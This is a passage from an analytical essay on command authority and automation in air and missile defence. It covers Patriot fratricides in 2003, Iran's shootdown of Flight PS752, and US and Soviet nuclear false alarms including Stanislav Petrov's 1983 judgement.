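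The later standard is better for judging a controller who depends on others for information. If investigators ask only whether a decision was reasonable given what the captain believed, nobody has to answer for how the belief came about. But the standard is unfair if it applies only to the captain, who can't check every console. It should also cover the people who supply the information and those who decide that a ship is ready to rely on it.

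The remedies differ as well. Vincennes's radar data were correct, and the crew needed a clearer display or another person to read them. Carlson could have provided that reading from 18 miles away with almost no new data. A second sailor reading Gettysburg's screens would have seen the same two unknown tracks, because nobody relying on that equipment had the missing IFF replies. Gettysburg needed information from a separate source, above all from the carrier, whose staff were in a position to know which of its jets had not yet landed.

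Limits on their final authority might have helped both captains. If Rogers had been restricted in where he could take the ship and for what purpose, an order to stay out of the gunfight would have left him more time and attention for an aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas. For Hodges, the limit would have applied to firing. While the IFF system was unreliable and the carrier was recovering aircraft, Gettysburg could have been free to shoot at tracks that showed clear signs of being missiles but required to check any unknown track with the carrier first. A 30-second check would have let a real cruise missile come 7.5 km closer. The group's commanders would have had to decide beforehand whether that was an acceptable risk, and they could have seen the need for the rule only if someone had told them that the IFF system was failing.

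## Missile batteries cut off from the wider picture: Iraq in 2003 and Tehran in 2020

The cruiser Gettysburg had a carrier, a radar aircraft and an admiral's staff within radio range when it fired on its own side's jets. A missile battery on land can have far less support. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. On 8 January 2020, an Iranian crew near Tehran shot down a Ukrainian airliner and killed all 176 people aboard. The crew responsible for the first Patriot shootdown and the Iranian crew both had poor or no contact with the people who knew what else was flying.

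A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station with a crew of three. In Iraq its job was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged that Patriot had done its main job well. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none did any damage. But the board found that Patriot's communication links with other air-defence systems, and the means of matching one sensor's tracks with another's, were not good enough, so a battery could be "very much alone".

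### A Tornado that fitted the profile of a missile

At 2.48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent, a little below 18,000 feet, when a Patriot missile hit it, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, 2004).

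The crew got that classification from Patriot's computer, which compares a track's flight profile, roughly its speed and path, with stored criteria. The computer also takes account of other characteristics, including whether the track answers an IFF query. An anti-radiation missile comes down fast and straight at the radar. The criteria had to cover the many types available worldwide, so they were very broad, and a jet descending towards a base near the battery could meet them. The board thought the Army should have made them much narrower, based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

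The battery crew queried the track and got no reply. Patriot could query aircraft in Mode 4, which is encrypted, or in Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used over Iraq. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but its Mode 1 codes had not been loaded. The Tornado's own transponder had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, which triggered no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested Mode 4 successfully before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The coalition had a procedure for returning without IFF, but the airmen believed theirs was working and so had no reason to use it.

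The lack of a reply was already one of the grounds for the computer's classification, so the unanswered query was not independent evidence, though it may have seemed to confirm the classification. Independent evidence would have had to come from someone who knew which aircraft were returning and by what route. The battery's communications suite was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder if they had had a wider picture. Their isolation may also have made the Mode 1 codes harder to get.

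The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little time on how to spot a false alarm. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's path changed. But waiting would have been hard because they thought a missile was coming straight at them, and the rules on self-defence let them fire without asking anyone. The board found that they had obeyed those rules. It criticised the rules themselves and the planners who had routed returning aircraft without allowing for the Patriots' positions and range.

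Because missiles were so rare compared with friendly flights, the computer's classification was also less reliable than the crew had learned to assume. The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition flights and nine ballistic missile engagements during 30 days of war. If the software had mistaken only one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile, it would have produced 41 false missiles alongside nine real ones, and a missile symbol would have been right 18% of the time. At one mistake in 10,000 flights, the figure rises to 69%. The real system needed an even lower error rate, because some 60 Patriot units were in the field and many radars could observe and misclassify the same flight.

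Genuine anti-radiation missiles were even rarer. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), American Patriot units fired in 11 engagements, nine against real ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so none was against a genuine anti-radiation missile.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

Two days after the loss of the Tornado, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and hit it with a missile. Nobody was hurt. By then commanders wanted a second check before any Patriot fired, but they could not turn the automation off, because a ballistic missile arrives too fast for people to direct each step of an interception.

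John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and later led the Army's study of its crews. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, and an automatic mode, with a human on the loop. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the commanders' solution, which was to leave the batteries in automatic mode and put the launchers on standby.

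| Engagement mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Cannot fire | Fires if the operator approves |
| Automatic | Cannot fire | Fires unless the operator stops it |

On 2 April a false ballistic missile track appeared on the screens. Hawley attributes it to electromagnetic interference, and *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software in military accidents, explains how it could arise. When Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false ballistic missile trajectory, known as a ghost track. The tactical director, the officer coordinating the batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."

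According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for a possible engagement, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Its PAC-3 interceptor switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. The seeker looked for a ballistic missile, found none, and picked up a nearby US Navy F/A-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was 30 (Riggs, 2004, *Blue On Blue*). Hawley doubts that the crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

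An order to ready a launcher sounds like preparation to fire, and with the batteries in semi-automatic mode it would have been only that, but in automatic mode it authorised a shot. The commanders had added a human check, but they had put it on a switch whose label suggested preparation. The check worked only if the person giving the order remembered which mode was set on someone else's console.

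Investigators nevertheless concentrated on the people at the controls. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that a military inquiry blamed errors by operators at two Patriot batteries. The Army's board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who had not stopped the interceptor after launch. Hawley considers that unwarranted and a clear case of hindsight, since the crews had done what their training and their commanders had taught them. White's father, a former combat pilot, also said he did not hold the crews responsible. The director did make a mistake about the mode, but the commanders who improvised the standby arrangement could have foreseen it, and they had more time to think than the director had.

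### Hawley on supervising automation

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s built to fight the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, so it was not designed for a sky full of friendly aircraft. Patriot works much lower down, where tracks are more crowded and ambiguous. Hawley calls its engagement software "brittle", meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic to engage Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles, and the Army came out of the war with what Hawley regards as unwarranted trust in the system. There had been reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no losses that would have forced the Army to reconsider.

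Hawley described the dangers in a 1992 working paper, but it had no effect. After the 2003 shootdowns, a technical specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco published a later version in 2005 as *The Human Side of Automation*, which uses a ten-level scale of automation devised by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. Patriot's two modes correspond roughly to levels five and six on that scale.

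The operator's job changes far more than one step on a scale suggests. People who direct each engagement themselves have to build up a picture of the sky to do the work. Those who supervise a computer can go for days without needing one, then have to assemble it at once when something looks wrong. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the study of the crews, described their shifts as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" and wanted to know how to make them vigilant at the right time. Hawley replied that people are very bad at sustained monitoring and that it is unrealistic to expect it of them.

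*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) describes a Catch-22 in which designers automate a task because they think the machine will do it better than a person, then keep a person there to overrule the machine when it is wrong. The Pentagon requires "positive human control" of such weapons but, according to Hawley, has never clearly defined it. The paper proposes a definition that requires a decision to shoot or not to come from conscious problem solving, not uncritical acceptance of the system's recommendation. The missile crew that shot down the Tornado would probably have failed that test, although they were fully trained and broke no rule. They launched the missile themselves, but the computer had supplied both the conclusion and most of the evidence for it.

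The Army could have prevented some of this. After 1991 it cut the training of Patriot crews and staffed them with less experienced soldiers. The remaining training rewarded rote drills, which prepare crews poorly for the rare case in which the machine is wrong. Hawley argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is, in effect, fully automated.

Patriot soldiers rank the problem differently. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, interviewed 29 crew members, trainers and evaluators and asked them to rank eight problems from one to eight by the harm each could do to a mission, with eight the worst. An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked worst, averaging 6.9. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it, came second from bottom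 at 3.0. Losing track of the system's mode, the mistake behind White's death, fell in the middle at 4.3.

That evidence against Hawley is weaker than it looks, because people who trust a machine too much are unlikely to mention overtrust as a worry. Experiments can measure the tendency more directly than interviews. The specialist warrant officers, who knew the system best, were also more concerned about automation bias than other soldiers, although the groups were too small for a statistical comparison. A crew that does not understand how the system produces a classification has little basis for doubting it.

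Accounts differ more sharply on the remedy. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control of a battery's major actions, supported by new software, displays and training. *Machine Failing* traces the fault back to how the Army bought its software. Raytheon, the main contractor, developed Patriot in a fixed sequence that left feedback from soldiers until the end, when the basic design was too expensive to change. Testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the flaw or taught crews about it. On this view, even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to overrule the system.

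Both remedies would have helped the Tornado, but tighter criteria would have done so without requiring extra time from anyone. More operator control is the better protection against undiscovered errors, provided that the operator has information besides the computer's own output. Hawley does not want to abolish the automatic mode. He accepts that a mass attack by ballistic missiles could overwhelm operators who insisted on approving every shot.

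### What changed, and at what price

The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, made the quickest change. After the F/A-18 went down, it barred them from firing, even in self-defence, unless its controlling authority specifically allowed it. Hawley points out that there is often no time to request permission when a ballistic missile is incoming, so the order practically took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to have no more missiles on the way. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley described them in 2017.

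The Army added oversight of firing decisions and put incidents like those of 2003 into its training. It now teaches crews to question the computer's classifications, and Hawley thinks the most important change is that the Army accepts the system can be wrong. But it did not lengthen training substantially, and soldiers still moved on before they became really proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, similar mistakes kept occurring, especially when events departed from the script.

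The commander-in-chief of RAF Strike Command recommended that a controller check every aircraft's IFF after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. With either of these modest measures, the crew could have learned that their transponder had failed while they still had time to use the procedure for returning without one.

### Flight PS752

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at American positions in Iraq and prepared for an American counter-attack. The Revolutionary Guards had placed mobile air-defence units around Tehran, including a Tor-M1, a tracked vehicle with its own radar and short-range missiles. Tehran's international airport stayed open, but the armed forces had taken over approving departures so that the air-defence network would be notified of each airliner before it started its engines.

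Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 followed that procedure. The times below come from the Iranian Civil Aviation Organization's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020). They are converted to Tehran time and are accurate to about three seconds.

| Tehran time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:53:48 | Air traffic control passes the flight's request to the Air Defense Coordination Center, which approves it |
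| 06:10:20 | The airport tower clears the flight for take-off |
| 06:13:56 | The Tor operator detects the airliner |
| 06:14:21 | The operator reports a target, but the message does not get through |
| 06:14:41 | The operator fires the first missile |
| 06:14:59 | The first warhead is triggered near the aircraft, whose transponder signals stop |
| 06:15:11 | The operator fires a second missile |
| 06:18:23 | The aircraft crashes |

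The crew had moved their vehicle that night. A radar has to be realigned with north after it is moved, and the crew's alignment was off by 107 degrees. The airliner was southeast of the vehicle, in the direction of the airport, at a true bearing of 143 degrees, but the operator saw it in the west-southwest, at 250 degrees. It was flying northwest, away from the airport, but appeared on the screen to be heading northeast towards Tehran from the general direction of Iraq.

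A rotated screen shows the wrong direction but the correct distance, speed and height. The aircraft was climbing normally along its planned route, so those readings could have suggested an airliner. But senior officers had warned the units several times that night of incoming cruise missiles, and the Guards' aerospace commander, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, later said the operator had mistaken the aircraft for one. Like Rogers on Vincennes, the operator was expecting an attack, and the false direction made the aircraft easier to mistake for a missile.

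The remaining safeguard required the operator to report a target to a coordination centre and receive an order before firing. If he could not reach the centre and no order came, he was not to fire. He sent his report, heard nothing for 20 seconds and launched. Hajizadeh said the operator had ten seconds to decide, which is hard to reconcile with a timeline showing 45 seconds between detection and launch.

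The operator fired again 30 seconds after the first launch because the radar showed the target still flying, which did not help him identify it. He still had no order to fire, and nobody stopped him. In its final report, published in March 2021, Iran considered it likely that the second missile "did not affect the aircraft", according to Iran International's *Ukrainian Flight Shot Down As Misidentified Target, Iran Final Report Claims*. Canadian investigators could not establish how much damage it did.

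A working line might have saved the flight, because the air-defence network had approved its departure 20 minutes earlier. FlightGlobal reported that the civil-military coordination centre was also receiving civilian radar data. Anyone who compared the operator's report with those data would have found no aircraft where he saw one, and an airliner at the same distance in a direction where he saw nothing. That mismatch would have exposed the misalignment. However, a distant officer who only checked the southwest for a low-flying missile could have concluded that only the Tor had detected it. For the check to work, the centre would have had to compare the two pictures, not just approve or refuse what the operator described.

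### Iran's account and Canada's objections

Iranian officials denied for three days that a missile had hit the aircraft. After admitting it, Iran described the shootdown as a chain of four errors: the misalignment, the lost message, the misidentification and the launch without permission. Its investigators argued that the flight would have survived if any one of them had not occurred. They treated the armed forces' decisions as outside the scope of their investigation, which left their account focused on the operator.

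The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) rejects that emphasis. Its team of officials, who drew on classified information, agreed that the radar was probably misaligned and gave the error as 105 degrees, the figure in Iran's final report. They had no information contradicting the claim that the operator fired without approval, and found no evidence that the shootdown was premeditated. But they held the commanders responsible for putting a battery on high alert beside a working airport, judging the risk to departing flights "low", and failing to warn airlines. The only precaution that applied to this flight was that it needed approval before take-off.

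The Canadians also asked why nobody had noticed the misalignment earlier. Nine other flights left the airport that morning before PS752, four of them after Iran said the vehicle had moved. Those four would have appeared to come from the wrong direction. If the operator had followed the same procedure for them, his superiors would have had several chances to see that something was wrong. Iran answered that the unit was on standby until about five minutes before PS752 took off. The Canadians thought that implausible on a night when Iran expected an attack. They are probably right, but they had no record of the operator contacting his superiors about the earlier flights and inferred it from standard procedure. Their criticism of Iran for leaving its airspace open is stronger, because it holds whether or not the unit was on standby.

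The two sides disagree less about why the message was lost. Hajizadeh suggested the network might have been overloaded or jammed. The Canadian team found no evidence of jamming but considered overload plausible, either of the equipment or of the people handling the reports. Overload would reflect worse on Iran's planners than jamming, because a night of high alert beside a busy airport was bound to produce many reports. Iran never explained whether the unit had a backup line. *Operator Action #1*, a chapter of the Canadian report, adds that Iran did not identify the coordination centre's location or its place in the chain of command, so outsiders cannot tell whether the people the operator was calling had the civilian radar picture.

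The legal dispute continued after both reports. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom delivered a joint notice of claim to Iran in June 2021, according to FDD (2021), a Washington research institute. In April 2023 an Iranian military court convicted ten people and sentenced one of them, a commander, to 13 years in prison. The four countries took Iran to the International Court of Justice that July. They also complained to the International Civil Aviation Organization, whose council ruled in March 2025 that it had jurisdiction. Iran appealed that decision to the International Court of Justice a month later. Both cases were still open in 2025, with no ruling on Iran's responsibility.

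### What silence on the line should mean

A commander has to decide in advance whether a battery that cannot reach its headquarters may fire. Under the command by negation that governed Gettysburg, a crew could fire unless a superior objected, so losing contact left it free to do so. Iran's rule required a superior's approval, so a crew that lost contact was not allowed to fire. The isolated Patriot battery in 2003 was under an intermediate rule that allowed it to fire only in self-defence.

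The choice matters only when the line to headquarters fails. Suppose the line fails for one report in five, headquarters makes the right decision on 95% of the reports it receives, and the crew follow the rule.

| | Silence means fire | Silence means hold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless targets shot at | 24% | 4% |
| Real attackers engaged | 96% | 76% |

Switching from one rule to the other changes both figures by 20 percentage points, the failure rate of the line. Which rule does better depends on how many reported threats are real. Near an open airport, perhaps one in 100 is. For every 100 reports, a crew that treats silence as permission to fire would shoot at about 24 harmless aircraft, compared with four for a crew that holds fire. Either crew would probably engage the one attacker. If the authorities had closed the airspace and 90 of the 100 reports were real, holding fire would spare only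 two harmless aircraft and let 18 more attackers through. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest Iran's rule of holding fire was right for airspace it had chosen to keep open.

The rule's weakness was that the launcher could fire without an order. A lock that released only on a signal from headquarters would have stopped both missiles, but it would also have let an enemy disarm the battery by jamming the line, which is why air-defence forces are reluctant to rely on one. A simpler improvement is an automatic acknowledgement, so that an operator knows whether a message never arrived or somebody is still considering it. The rule could then specify how long to wait and which backup line to try. Iran's published account mentions neither a waiting time nor a backup line.

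Commanders who cannot accept a complete ban on firing by isolated crews could allow a narrow exception, for instance for a target flying low and fast on a path no airliner would take. PS752 was climbing at a normal height and would not have qualified. But the software's criteria for identifying such a target have to be as narrow as the written rule. The Patriot crew in Kuwait was also allowed to fire only in self-defence, but that limit did not protect the Tornado because the computer's criteria for an attacking missile were broad enough to include a jet coming in to land.

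## Nuclear warning and the authority to launch

The missile crews in Kuwait and near Tehran were physically able to fire without an order from above. The United States tries to deny its nuclear crews that ability and leaves the decision to the president. The president can order a nuclear strike without the agreement of military advisers or Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020). Senior officers can give advice, but they must then transmit and carry out the order.

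The US president's authority to launch nuclear weapons began as a restraint on the armed forces. After the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, commanders planned to drop another bomb on 19 August. President Truman told them not to do so without his explicit approval, according to *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025). In 1948 the National Security Council adopted a policy that left the decision to the president. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces the power largely to policy tradition, while the Congressional Research Service considers it inherent in the president's role as commander-in-chief. The disagreement matters to would-be reformers because Congress can change a tradition much more easily than a constitutional power.

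### From a warning to a launch

If missiles were launched at the United States, satellites would first detect the heat of their engines, and ground radars would then track them. Both send data to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters in Colorado, whose commander judges whether an attack is under way. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes the three kinds of conference call through which a warning moved upwards at the time.

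| Conference | Who takes part | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at four command posts | 3,703 routine, 147 for possible threats |
| Threat assessment | More senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | 0 |

One of the four command posts belonged to NORAD and one to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The other two were the Pentagon's main centre and its reserve.

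A military aide stays close to the president with a briefcase containing the strike options. To order a strike, the president chooses an option and proves his identity with a code from a card. The Pentagon's command centre then sends the crews a short encrypted message, which they check against codes kept in a safe. In a missile field, two officers in an underground control centre have to turn their keys together, and a second centre normally has to do the same before any missile launches.

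The two-person rule stops a lone officer from launching a weapon and makes a forged order harder to pass off. It does not test the reason for the order. Both officers read the same message, and neither has separate evidence of an attack, so a genuine order based on a false alarm would pass every check. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but a crew underground would know almost nothing about what might make it illegal. The commanders advising the president would know more and could object, but the president does not need their consent. The Congressional Research Service notes that General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that his role was to advise.

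The shortage of time comes mainly from launch on warning, which means firing missiles before the enemy's warheads land, based on sensor data. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. As an illustration, suppose that detection takes 2 minutes, assessment 6, reaching and briefing the president 3, and sending the order and getting the missiles clear of their silos 5. The president then has 14 minutes to decide. If a submarine fires from nearby and its missile arrives in 12 minutes, the same steps take 4 minutes longer than the flight, leaving no time for a decision. Robert Gates, a former White House official who later became defense secretary, put the president's time at three to seven minutes.

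In October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned William Odom, a White House military aide, at four in the morning about a submarine missile off Oregon. It was a false alarm. Odom said the call made him wonder how to use the "remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

He was already sceptical of launching on warning. That autumn he argued in a memorandum that the sensors were "just not good enough to let us know that our ICBMs are under attack", and that the American missiles would hit "empty Soviet silos" (National Security Archive, 2019). The United States also has missile submarines at sea, which an attack on American silos would not destroy, so a president who waited could lose most of the land-based missiles and still be able to retaliate.

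### Test data on live screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. Press reports said someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, and many accounts still repeat this. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this explanation a distortion, because software for testing NORAD's new computers produced the false attack and somehow reached the live display. After a four-month investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault.

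Defense Secretary Harold Brown's minute-by-minute account to President Carter is attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The false attack appeared automatically at the other command posts, but SAC and the Pentagon also received data directly from some of the sensors. Within 60 seconds, officers there had noticed that the sensor data did not match the attack on their displays. The satellites and radars were working normally. The satellites showed no launches, and the radars had detected no submarine missiles. A threat assessment conference judged the alarm false less than six minutes after it began. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts the duration at eight minutes, with the test data live for three of them.

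NORAD's commander and the officers on that conference call had the power to dismiss the alarm. They used it before the warning reached Carter, so he had nothing to decide. By then, other people had already sent up ten fighters and the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, without the president on board.

Accounts differ on how close the nuclear forces came to acting. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes missile crews strapping themselves into their chairs and preparing to launch. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that no nuclear force had raised its alert. Brown had the best access to the records, but also an interest in reassuring the president. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter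 that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

NORAD then built a separate $16 million test centre so that nobody would need to test software on the live system, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors.

### A failed chip, June 1980

The test centre could not prevent the next failure, which was in the equipment that sent NORAD's conclusions to the other command posts. NORAD constantly transmitted a message to show that the lines were working. It had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In late May 1980, a 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

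On 28 May SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the officers ignored it. The alarm of 3 June lasted much longer. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the times below, given in Washington time, from declassified documents that differ slightly.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:25 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine missiles, then 200 |
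| 02:27 | SAC's duty controller sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 02:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 02:29 | SAC's display has cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stay aboard |
| 02:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 02:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 02:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a missile display conference |
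| 02:49 | The duty officer raises it to a threat assessment conference |
| 02:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 02:54 | NORAD formally declares that there is no threat |
| 02:58 | SAC ends its alert |

The sensors again contradicted the alarm. The officers could see that the satellites and radars showed nothing, that the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and that command posts had different numbers. NORAD's commander again had the authority to declare the warning false, and NORAD reported after three minutes that it saw nothing, yet the incident lasted 33 minutes. Hart and Goldwater accept that the duty officer called the more senior conference to close the matter and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation too generous, and he has a point, because the conference itself set off further steps. The senators report that the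 Pacific Command's aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had ruled out an attack. In Podvig's timeline, it took off three minutes before the formal declaration.

Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at about 3 a.m., probably on 3 June 1980, to report 2,200 incoming missiles. Brzezinski was about to call Carter when Odom rang again to say that other systems showed no launches. In his memoirs, Gates blames exercise tapes, which would put the call in November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June. The hour and the missile count, which is made up of twos and zeros, both fit the June false alarm.

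SAC's duty controller had final authority over starting the bombers' engines and could use it on ambiguous data. Hart and Goldwater defend this as prudent, since the bombers had only minutes to escape a real attack and sending them on a nuclear mission would have required many further steps. This limited authority is sensible because starting the engines protects the force and is easy to reverse. But on 6 June, as NORAD tried to reproduce the fault, the false missile warnings reappeared and SAC sent its crews out again, even though everyone knew by then that the system was faulty. SAC took 17 minutes to stand down, although NORAD had said immediately that it had no confidence in the displays.

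Brown had told Carter after the 1979 alarm that the system corrected its errors before they became dangerous. But in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), he told Carter that the failures had further weakened his own confidence in the computers. NORAD's own screens received the data by another route and never showed the false missiles, so its staff could not see what they were sending to everyone else.

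The repairs included a screen at NORAD showing its outgoing messages, a different format for the line test and stronger error checks. SAC also told its duty officer to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the crews. This check cost almost nothing and would probably have kept the crews in their barracks on both occasions. GAO told Congress in 1985 that false events had continued despite these changes.

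### Stanislav Petrov, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren went off in a bunker south of Moscow where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty. His job was to validate warnings from satellites that watched American missile fields. The computer reported one launch from the United States, then four more.

Soviet radars could give about 15 minutes' warning of an attack, and the satellites, which were new that year, might extend that to 30. They viewed the missile fields at a shallow angle so that rockets would show up against the blackness of space. *Colonel Petrov's good judgment*, a companion article by Forden and colleagues, says the alarm was probably caused by sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, the satellite and an American missile base in Montana lined up so that the clouds could have acted as mirrors. The reflected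 light would have looked like the glow of rocket engines, and several clouds like several launches. This explanation is partly a guess, but soon afterwards the Soviet Union began using a satellite that viewed the same fields from a very different angle.

Petrov had no independent reading that could immediately confirm or refute the warning. Ground radars eventually showed nothing unusual, as Physics Today notes, but missiles from Montana would have taken many minutes to come within their range. He reasoned that the United States would start a war only with a massive attack, so five missiles made no sense, and he doubted the new system. He phoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. He told the BBC that he realised only 23 minutes later that nothing had happened.

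Petrov had no authority to launch missiles. He could only judge whether an alarm was real, much as an air-defence officer identifies a track, and his judgement was not final. Podvig (2022), in *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983?*, counts at least three levels of command above him and argues that one of them would certainly have recognised the alarm as false. The alarm also went up the chain automatically, so Petrov could contradict it but not stop it.

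The larger disagreement is over what Soviet leaders would have done if nobody had contradicted the warning. Podvig argues that they planned to retaliate only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil, and that on a warning alone they would at most have issued a preliminary command to prepare the forces. The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* calls a retaliatory strike almost certain in the political climate of 1983. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who studied both countries' command systems, also thought the leaders would have retaliated.

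Podvig's account is better supported, because it rests on how the Soviet Union had built and organised its forces. But we cannot infer from plans what frightened leaders would have done, and Podvig himself writes that nobody knows what would have followed if Petrov had confirmed the attack. Petrov told the BBC that nobody above him "would have said a word against it". If he was right, the levels above him were a weaker check than they appear in the formal chain of command.

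### When two kinds of sensor agree

American warning officers look for evidence of an attack from both a satellite and a radar before they treat it as confirmed. Hart and Goldwater call this "dual phenomenology" and describe it as a fundamental feature of the system's design. A satellite detects heat, while a radar bounces radio waves off a solid object, so sunlight on a cloud can cause a false alarm from the satellite but not from the radar. The rule guides the officers who assess a warning, but no law stops a president from acting on a warning from one sensor.

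The four threat assessment conferences in 18 months allow a rough calculation with the Bayes rule used earlier for air defence. If false alarms that serious continue at the same rate, between two and three a year, and the chance of a real attack in any year is 1 in 100, then the chance that such an alarm is real is about 1 in 270 before anyone checks a second sensor. Suppose the second sensor would detect 95% of real attacks and wrongly confirm only one false alarm in 1,000. On these assumptions, it is much better at cancelling an alarm than at justifying a launch. If it shows nothing, the chance of an attack falls to about 1 in 5,000. If it confirms the alarm, the chance rises to 78%, which still leaves more than one chance in five that no attack is under way.

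Satellites and radars can also agree because both have detected a real rocket that is not part of an attack. One of the four conferences followed a Soviet training exercise in March 1980 in which one of four submarine-launched missiles seemed at first to be heading for the United States. Even if satellites and radars had both reported those missiles accurately, their data could not have shown whether the Soviet Union intended to attack.

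Russia had a similar scare on 25 January 1995, when its radars detected a research rocket launched from Norway to study the northern lights. Forden and colleagues show that the rocket's upper stages looked like an American Trident submarine missile at the height where the radars first detected them. The rocket was flying away from Russia, but on a path suited to a nuclear explosion that would blind the radars before a larger attack. President Boris Yeltsin became directly involved. Russia could tell from its satellites that no missiles had left the American fields, which was strong evidence against a larger attack from land. It could not rule out an attack from other submarines, which may be why the alert lasted about ten minutes. The episode also weakens Petrov's rule of thumb, since an attacker might have a reason to begin with a single missile.

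Five years later, according to the same article, most of those satellites had failed and Russia had lost much of its ability to make that check. It later launched new ones, but the *Blog archive* of the Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces project reported in March 2025 that only three satellites seemed to be left, and in December that this part of the system was "not in good shape". Americans also have reason to worry, because Russian leaders can use a working satellite to see that no attack is coming.

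Waiting for the second sensor leaves less time to decide. Early-warning radars detect an intercontinental missile about 15 minutes before impact, halfway through its flight. If assessment, briefing and sending the order took as long as in the earlier calculation, a president who waited for the radars would have 1 minute to decide instead of 14. If the missile came from a nearby submarine, there may be no time to decide after the second reading. A government that requires both sensors to agree and also wants to be able to launch on warning therefore leaves the president very little time to think.

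### The dispute over sole authority

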